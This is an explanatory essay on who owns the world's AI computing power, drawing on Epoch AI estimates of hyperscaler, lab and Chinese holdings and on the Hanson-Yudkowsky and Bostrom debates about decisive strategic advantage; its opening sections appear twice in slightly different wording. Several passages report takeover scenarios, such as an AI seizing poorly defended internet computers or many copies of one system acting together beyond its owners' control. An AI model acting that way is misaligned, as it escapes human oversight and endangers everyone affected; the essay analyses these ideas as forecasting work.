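# Who holds the world's computing power, and whether advanced AI would stay in a few hands

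## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to build and run artificial intelligence. Almost everyone has a little of it. Phones, laptops and game consoles contain billions of processors, universities run their own clusters, and anyone with a bank card can rent a data-centre chip by the hour. Yet a few very rich institutions hold most of the chips that can produce the strongest AI systems. People cite both facts when they argue about who will have power once AI is far more capable. Some infer that the technology is too widespread for anyone to monopolise, while others infer that a handful of companies already have.

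According to the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), access to compute affects who can build AI and who profits from it, and it strengthens firms that already dominate the technology industry. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly argues that the supply chain and the cost of development favour incumbents, and that the industry looks likely to become less competitive. The rental market works against this concentration. In a 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist James Miller argued that a group with $300 million should not buy a $300 million computer, because it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware if it needed only a thousand hours of off-peak time. Renting does make access more equal, but renters depend on owners who can refuse them,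 so wide access can exist alongside narrow ownership.

### Chips, operations and models

People count compute either as a stock of chips or as a number of operations performed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in AI training. If all eight billion people alive each did one sum per second, they would need about a day and a half to match what one H100 can do in a second.

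Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the H100's rated speed counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e total may differ a good deal in what they can train.

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets these weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better on its training data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. The frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models and keep the weights of their best models private. They train and run those models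 in very large data centres, many of which belong to the hyperscalers, which in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Anyone can rent an H100 chip, but at 40 per cent of its rated speed, a single one would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them, wired together and running at the same rate, would need about a month, but hardly anyone can rent a fleet that large.

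AI needs data and algorithms as well as compute, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) singles out compute because chips are physical objects. Their owner can shut others out, outsiders can detect and count large collections of them, and a small number of firms control several steps in making them. Ideas, data and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them takes nothing away from another's. The paper also warns that some specialised systems do impressive and possibly dangerous things with little compute, so whoever controls the large collections of chips does not control all of AI.

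### How much power is decisive

Owning chips falls far short of ruling people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The level required changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

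Bostrom's historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had such an advantage or been able to build one. Members of Katja Grace's online reading group disagreed about this example in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One objected that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the bombing of a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace made the more relevant point that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to do the same.

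The group also estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too strong, because controlling the right small part of the economy, such as the armies, might be enough. Christiano doubted that a firm could gain that kind of control by force, and thought it more likely that others would confiscate its assets. He thought AI was exceptional only if its capabilities changed very fast.

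### Three outcomes

Arguments about compute tend to run three outcomes together:

- A few organisations hold advanced AI and nobody else can build it, much as a few firms make large passenger jets.
- One organisation pulls away from all the others.
- One AI system pulls away, perhaps running as a great many copies, with or without the consent of the organisation that built it.

Evidence for one of these ideas may provide almost no support for the next. If five companies own nearly all the relevant chips and their models are equally good, advanced AI has stayed in a few hands, but no company has a lead. If one company does gain a lead, it may use dozens of different models, controlled by a board, a government and several thousand employees who disagree with one another. In that case, no single system has gained an advantage.

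Bostrom thought that the risk of infighting would restrain human conspirators more than it would restrain a machine. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Everyone involved has a reason to leave the rules alone, because they could be shut out next. A single unified agent would not face this risk.

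Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson were already disagreeing in 2008 about whether many copies of one mind amount to a single agent. Shulman, then with the Singularity Institute, a research group on advanced AI, was discussing brain emulations, programs that reproduce a particular person's brain in detail. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he argues that copying one loyal mind a million times would produce a cartel of unheard-of size and cohesion, especially if the project regularly reset the copies to a saved state. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Copies of a present-day model do start from identical weights, which satisfies part of Shulman's premise. But they work for different customers on different instructions, and a common origin doesn't settle whether they would act together.

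### Why each half cuts both ways

If many parties have serious compute, a leader faces more rivals who can copy it, compete with it or join forces against it, but anyone who wants to prevent a reckless project has more parties to watch. If few have it, there are fewer candidates for dominance and fewer parties to watch, but the winner has fewer rivals to beat. With five parties, for example, the winner has to beat only four others, and a government that could inspect all five computing fleets could also seize them.

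Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor ends up far ahead of the rest. The spread of results widens when resources are unequal, when earlier wins help with later ones, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It narrows when there are leaks, shared standards, or suppliers who gain when their customers gain. He also said that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. This is true when results are distributed roughly like human heights. When rare successes are enormous, as with returns on start-up companies, adding competitors can widen the gap between the top two. So spreading AI development among more competitors reduces the leader's margin over the runner-up only if AI research results are distributed more like heights than like start-up returns.

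Computers spread among many owners provide a check on a leader only as long as those owners keep control of them, and a leader could acquire them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate, imagined an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. In Shulman's less dramatic version, a project rents or buys much of the world's existing hardware.

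Attempts to control AI can also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to regulate AI, list the centralisation of power among the risks of doing so.

### Would growth be local to one project?

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, held their debate on a shared blog in late 2008. They started from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on, in an intelligence explosion. They disagreed about where this would happen. In the "local" version, which Hanson later described in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), one AI system and a small team start with resources "that are tiny on a global scale" and find a big software innovation. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this version.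 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, quotes a passage in which he expected the rise to take weeks or hours, although he also wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. A fairly small change to a primate gave one species a lead that no other has closed. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own design would use each improvement to help make the next, which neither evolution nor human science has managed to do with the brain. In 2011 he said that AI projects borrowed little from one another, like species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species.

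Hanson looked to farming and industry for precedents. Northern Europe gained from industrialising early, but it needed trading partners, and others copied it. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours taking up farming. Hanson thought that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. His cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson also took Yudkowsky to be forecasting growth of over twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He had in mind some years to reach a critical point, and two to six orders of magnitude from there to advanced nanotechnology. Hanson gave the scenario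 a small probability and was glad that somebody was working on it.

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks compute mattered far more than Yudkowsky had realised. One comment is weak evidence, but Sastry and colleagues describe frontier development as increasingly synonymous with large compute budgets, which a project run from a basement would not have. Hanson worked mainly from a scenario in which brain emulations come first, but machine learning overtook them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano has since taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change. I think the record does favour Hanson's side on whether AI projects borrow from one another. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors built on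 it.

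## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity used to build and run artificial intelligence. Almost everyone has a little of it. Billions of phones, laptops and game consoles contain processors, universities run their own clusters, and anyone with a bank card can rent a data-centre chip by the hour. Yet a few very rich institutions hold most of the chips that can produce the strongest AI systems. People cite both facts when they argue about who will have power once AI is far more capable. Some infer that the technology is too widespread for anyone to control, while others infer that a handful of companies already control it.

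According to the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), access to compute affects who can build AI and who profits, and it strengthens firms that already dominate the technology industry. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly argues that the supply chain and the cost of development favour incumbents, and that the industry looks likely to become less competitive. The rental market reduces that advantage. In a 2008 blog post, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist James Miller argued that a group with $300 million should not buy a $300 million computer, because if it needed only a thousand hours of off-peak time, it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Wide access can still coexist with concentrated ownership, though, and renters depend on owners who can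 refuse them.

### Chips, operations and models

People measure compute either as a stock of chips or as a number of operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in AI training. If all eight billion people alive did one such operation every second, they would need about a day and a half to do what one H100 can do in a second at that speed.

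Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the H100's rated speed counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e total may differ a good deal in what they can train.

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the model does better on its training data. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or do work. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, keep the weights of their best systems private. They train and run those systems in very large data centres,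 many of which belong to companies known as hyperscalers. In the United States, these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Anyone can rent a single chip, but a large training run needs a fleet that hardly anyone can rent. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of them working together would need about a month.

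AI needs data and algorithms as well as compute, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them does not leave less for others. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can shut others out, and outsiders can detect and count large collections of them. A small number of firms also control several steps in making chips. The paper warns, however, that some specialised systems do impressive and possibly dangerous things with little compute, so controlling the large collections of chips does not mean controlling all of AI.

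### How much power is decisive

Owning chips falls far short of ruling people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most extreme form of power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

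Bostrom's historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had such an advantage or been able to get one. Members of an online reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about this example. One objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace made a point more relevant here, that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do the same.

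The group also considered an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the project with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the project might not need to outcompete the whole world, since controlling the right small part of the economy, such as the armies, might be enough. Christiano doubted that a firm could take control by force, and thought it more likely that others would confiscate its assets. He considered AI exceptional only if its capabilities changed very fast.

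### Three outcomes

Arguments about compute tend to run three outcomes together:

- A few organisations hold advanced AI and nobody else can build it, much as a few firms make large passenger jets.
- One organisation pulls away from all the others.
- One AI system pulls away, perhaps running as a great many copies, with or without the consent of the organisation that built it.

If five companies own nearly all the relevant chips and their models are equally good, advanced AI has stayed in a few hands but no company has a lead. If one company does pull ahead, it may use dozens of different models, controlled by a board, a government and several thousand employees who disagree with each other. In that case, no single system has gained anything from the company's lead.

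Bostrom thought infighting protects the world from human conspirators more than it would from a machine. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can do the same to the other 25, so everyone involved has a reason to leave the rules alone. A machine that acts as a single agent would not have this problem.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, and Robin Hanson were already debating in 2008 whether many copies of one mind would amount to a single agent. In the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman considers brain emulations, programs that reproduce a particular person's brain in detail. He argues that making many copies of one suitable mind would produce a cartel larger and more cohesive than any before it, especially if the project regularly reset the copies to a saved state. Hanson answered: "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment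 into factions?" Copies of a present-day model start from identical weights, which satisfies part of Shulman's premise. But they work for different customers on different instructions, and their common origin doesn't settle whether they would act together.

### Why each half cuts both ways

If many parties have large amounts of compute, a leader faces more rivals who can copy it, compete with it or join forces against it, but anyone who wants to prevent a reckless project also has more parties to restrain. If only a few have it, there are fewer candidates for dominance and fewer parties to restrain, but a leader also has fewer rivals to beat. With five holders, for example, the winner has to beat only four others. A government could inspect all five holders' chips, but it could also seize them.

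Hanson listed the conditions under which one competitor ends up far ahead of the rest. Unequal resources, early wins that help with later ones, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices all widen the spread of results. Leaks, shared standards, and suppliers who gain when their customers gain all narrow it. He also found that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less and the average by more. This is true when results are distributed roughly like human heights. When rare successes are enormous, as with returns on start-up companies, adding entrants can widen the gap between the top two, so the number of rivals alone is a weaker check on the leader than it looks.

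Scattered hardware limits a leader only while its owners keep control of it, and a leader could acquire it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate, imagined an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. In Shulman's less dramatic version, a project buys much of the existing hardware in several countries.

Regulators face the same difficulty when computing power is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues see compute as a promising way to govern AI, but they list the centralisation of power among the risks of using it for that purpose.

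### Would growth be local to one project?

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, held their debate on a blog in late 2008. It drew on the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. They disagreed about where this would happen. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the "local" version, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources "that are tiny on a global scale" and find a big innovation in the software. Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, quotes a passage in which he expected the rise to take weeks or hours, although he also wrote that a rise over two years would be fast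 enough for his argument.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain, which gave one species a lead that no other has closed. An AI able to rewrite its own design would use each improvement to help make the next, which people have not yet done with their own brains. He also said in 2011 that AI projects borrowed little from one another, like species, which share genes internally but otherwise evolve separately.

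Hanson drew on the histories of farming and industry. Northern Europe gained from industrialising early, but its regions depended on one another and on a large economy around them, and outsiders could copy what they did. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours taking up farming. He thought that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and he gave Douglas Engelbart as a cautionary example. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team showed the mouse and hypertext to the public in 1968, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be forecasting growth of over twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He had in mind some years to reach a critical point, and two to six orders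 of magnitude from there to nanotechnology. Hanson called the scenario improbable but not impossible, and he was content for people to prepare for it.

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks compute mattered far more than Yudkowsky had realised. That is only one comment, but Sastry and colleagues also describe frontier development as increasingly synonymous with large compute budgets, which doesn't fit the idea of a small project in a basement. Hanson worked mainly from a scenario in which brain emulations arrive first, but machine learning has overtaken them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has since taken over the case for gradual change. Hanson has so far been closer to right about projects borrowing from each other. Google researchers published the transformer, the design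 behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors built on it.

### Hardware or software as the last obstacle

Shulman's contribution to the debate put compute at the centre. Suppose a project's software can do its researchers' work for less than their wages. From then on the project needs chips, rather than experts, to go faster. Shulman wrote s for the accumulated stock of research, h for the project's hardware and e for the number of artificial researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

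ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e depends on s because research makes the software more efficient. If e rises in proportion to s, the stock doubles at regular intervals. If e rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. Multiply h by ten and any of these curves runs ten times as fast.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Rivals can invest in research too, and a firm that keeps its artificial researchers to itself gives up the money others would pay to rent them. Shulman replied that a firm that alone knew the design would get vastly more research for each dollar than anyone else. His argument therefore depends on the firm keeping the design secret, as well as having many artificial researchers.

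Two years later, he and Anders Sandberg asked what would follow if the last thing missing for human-level AI were hardware, and what would follow if it were software. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), started from a popular forecast that processors more powerful than the human brain will become cheap, that the software will follow within two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. They doubted that software would follow so reliably. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand working for ten.

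If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing as its makers can afford, so they will have little left for extra copies. Growth will at first go no faster than the supply of chips. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving, and whoever has the missing idea will have more computing than a single AI needs. With this "hardware overhang", they can run many copies, or very fast ones, at once. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be fairly smooth, while a late one would be sharp and give strong advantages to whoever moves first.

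Whether hardware or software is the obstacle to advanced AI affects who ends up with power. If it is hardware, only the richest can compete, but the winner cannot multiply its advantage quickly. If it is software, smaller groups also have a chance, but a winner with access to the chips already built could soon leave everyone else behind.

Modern AI has features of both the hardware and software cases. Frontier training strains the largest budgets, as in the hardware case. But by a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, while running the finished model takes about two. The chips that trained a model can therefore, in principle, run it on three times as much text in the same amount of time, which creates some overhang. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the current form of the software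 case, in which AI systems improve AI software on existing chips without waiting for new factories.

### The links in the chain

Compute could keep advanced AI in a few hands even if no lead ever became decisive. To get from there to one dominant organisation, or one dominant system, takes more. The evidence has to bear on each of these links:

1. A small number of owners control most of the chips that suit frontier AI, and renting does not undo that control.
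2. A frontier model costs more than all but a few organisations can pay.
3. Owners and suppliers can withhold compute from rivals, and the rivals cannot easily pool what they have.
4. Scattered computers cannot do the work of one large fleet.
5. Capabilities reach developers with less compute slowly, in spite of open weights, of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) and of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute that a given level of performance requires.
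6. A larger budget keeps buying a better model.
7. The leader's clock-time lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now, lasts long enough to yield a decisive strategic advantage.
8. Automated research and reinvested profits widen the gap faster than imitation closes it.
9. For a single AI system to pull away, its copies act together, and the people who own the chips cannot or do not stop them.

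## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

No public register lists the owners of the world's AI chips. Companies report what they earn and spend, and sometimes how much electricity their data centres use, but they rarely say how many chips they have. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that bases its estimates on this indirect evidence. It counts owners and users separately because OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own many that their frontier labs don't use.

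### How Epoch estimates ownership

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by starting with sales. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For a company such as Nvidia, dividing revenue by an average price gives a rough number of chips. Epoch then allocates the chips among buyers, as described in its *Methodology*. This is simple for some chips, since Google's TPUs go to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. For xAI, the Elon Musk company that SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, Epoch uses the capacity of the company's known data centres.

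Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners, because the company sells to almost everyone. It has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft alone at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch checks such estimates against what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept buying 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre output in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent. Epoch puts whatever it cannot assign to a named buyer in a category called "Other".

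Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than the 16-bit numbers long used for training, and an H100 handles them about twice as fast. On this measure, a Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch gives each input to its estimates a range, runs a model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median result with a 90 per cent interval. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly certain which has more computing power, because if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, both companies probably have more.

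Epoch uses "owner" loosely. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, but it may assign a data centre to a technology company even when outside investors own part of it or lenders hold it as collateral. The figures therefore show roughly who controls the hardware, but are a weaker guide to who bears the financial risk.

### The largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holding at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up almost 4 million H100e of Google's holding (3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

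Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, account for a good part of this concentration. If TPUs are left out of both the five hyperscalers' holdings and the world total, the hyperscalers' share drops from 71 to about 64 per cent. They buy only a little over half of what Nvidia sells, and their share of Nvidia's revenue fell at the end of 2025, when sales to its other customers were growing faster.

The 71 per cent may be a little low. Epoch published it on 14 April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction made the next day. Epoch had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once under "Other", which added about a million H100e to the world total. If the 71 per cent was calculated from the uncorrected total, the right figure is nearer 75 per cent.

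Later data suggest a much larger stock but don't yet break it down by owner. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. Together they came to about 12 million H100e, or 27 per cent of the compute deployed worldwide. If these figures are right, the world total is around 44 million H100e, more than double the number sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in a single quarter of 2026. Epoch can no longer assume that these all belong to Google, because Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

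### Rated speed and chips still in boxes

H100-equivalents reflect only rated speed, so they suit some kinds of work better than others. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on a chip's arithmetic speed than on its memory. It can be very inaccurate for inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. A fleet of new chips may therefore do far more inference than an older fleet with the same H100e total.

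Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Someone then has to build, ship and install the server and connect it to power. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation alone took it about three months, though by the end of the year it needed only weeks. Buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems had to wait months in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

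By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if the usual delay between sale and installation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Applying a single delay to every chip is crude. If two-thirds of chips spent a year in storage and buyers installed the rest at once, assuming a year's delay for all of them would undercount the number running, because sales have been growing so fast that the newest chips are the most numerous.

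### Companies, governments and countries

Private companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system used AI chips, stood on a single campus and reached at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest system then running. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for company systems. By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at a US national laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

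The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems probably belong mostly to companies, and the true shift to company ownership is likely larger. Public bodies can still rent computing power, but they no longer own the biggest machines.

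Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of computing performance was located in the United States and 15 per cent in China in March 2025. China's share had been about 20 per cent in 2019 and seemed to reach 40 per cent in early 2022, though that peak may only reflect gaps in the data. These shares are based on 16-bit operations, and on that measure China had 21 per cent as much compute as the United States. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same machines gave China 13 per cent as much (110,000 against 850,000), presumably because more of the chips in China lack a faster 8-bit mode.

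### China's share

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. The estimate excludes chips they rented in other countries and chips smuggled past American export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggling in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege smugglers diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The first method gave about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling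 is detected; Epoch allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, so the 5 per cent figure for China is out of date. The world total already included these chips because Nvidia had sold them, so only their recorded owner changes. Counting 660,000 H100e as China's raises its share to about 9 per cent, with a range of roughly 7 to 13 per cent across the interval. This fits a later estimate based on customs records and Chinese production. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

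Smuggling could therefore nearly double China's share, but that share would still be far smaller than the American one. China's own factories are not closing the gap either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates Huawei's output for 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and the capacity of a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site near Memphis.

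### The labs that use the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives most of those for 2024.

| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
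|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The evidence behind these rows varies a great deal in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and it knows roughly how much power each kind of server needs. This works out to a little over a kilowatt per H100e. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the going price of a chip-hour and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

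The main source for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo to investors from its rival OpenAI, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which seems low for that capacity, but the difference could plausibly be explained by cheaper chips or by most of Anthropic's growth coming late in the year. One Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Amazon's cheaper chips, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Its total was therefore probably above one million H100e, though the exact number is uncertain.

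Google's figure involves more guesswork. Epoch estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e and had 69 per cent of them running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, or 46 per cent overall:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million.

The estimate for Meta is made in the same way, with about half of its running chips going to its AI lab. Most of the rest run the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest, because the company has said how many chips its Memphis sites contain. Even so, Epoch's documentation puts it at 635,000, slightly more than the company announced, and Epoch assigns a one-in-three chance that part of a second block of chips was already running.

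The five rows aren't fully comparable. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, but OpenAI's probably doesn't, and including them could raise its total by up to a quarter. Not all of this compute goes into making better models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its fleet to serve customers, which left roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training.

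Because Google owns its chips, it can move them from its other businesses to its AI lab, DeepMind, an option that OpenAI lacks. On Epoch's middle estimates, if Google had moved all of its non-cloud compute to DeepMind, the lab would have had about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, a third more than OpenAI, without taking any chips from cloud customers. This would have been a major sacrifice, because the chips would have come from search, advertising and Google's other products. Meta's sharp turn towards frontier AI in late 2025 suggests that owners sometimes use this option. Ranking labs by current use therefore understates how much compute the labs inside large owners could get.

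### How large the five labs are

The five labs' middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. What share of the world's compute this represents depends on which chips go into the total:

| World total | What it counts | Five labs | OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Chips running, if installation takes two quarters | 51% | 15% |
| 16 million | Chips running, if installation takes one quarter | 38% | 11% |
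| 20 million | All chips sold | 31% | 9% |

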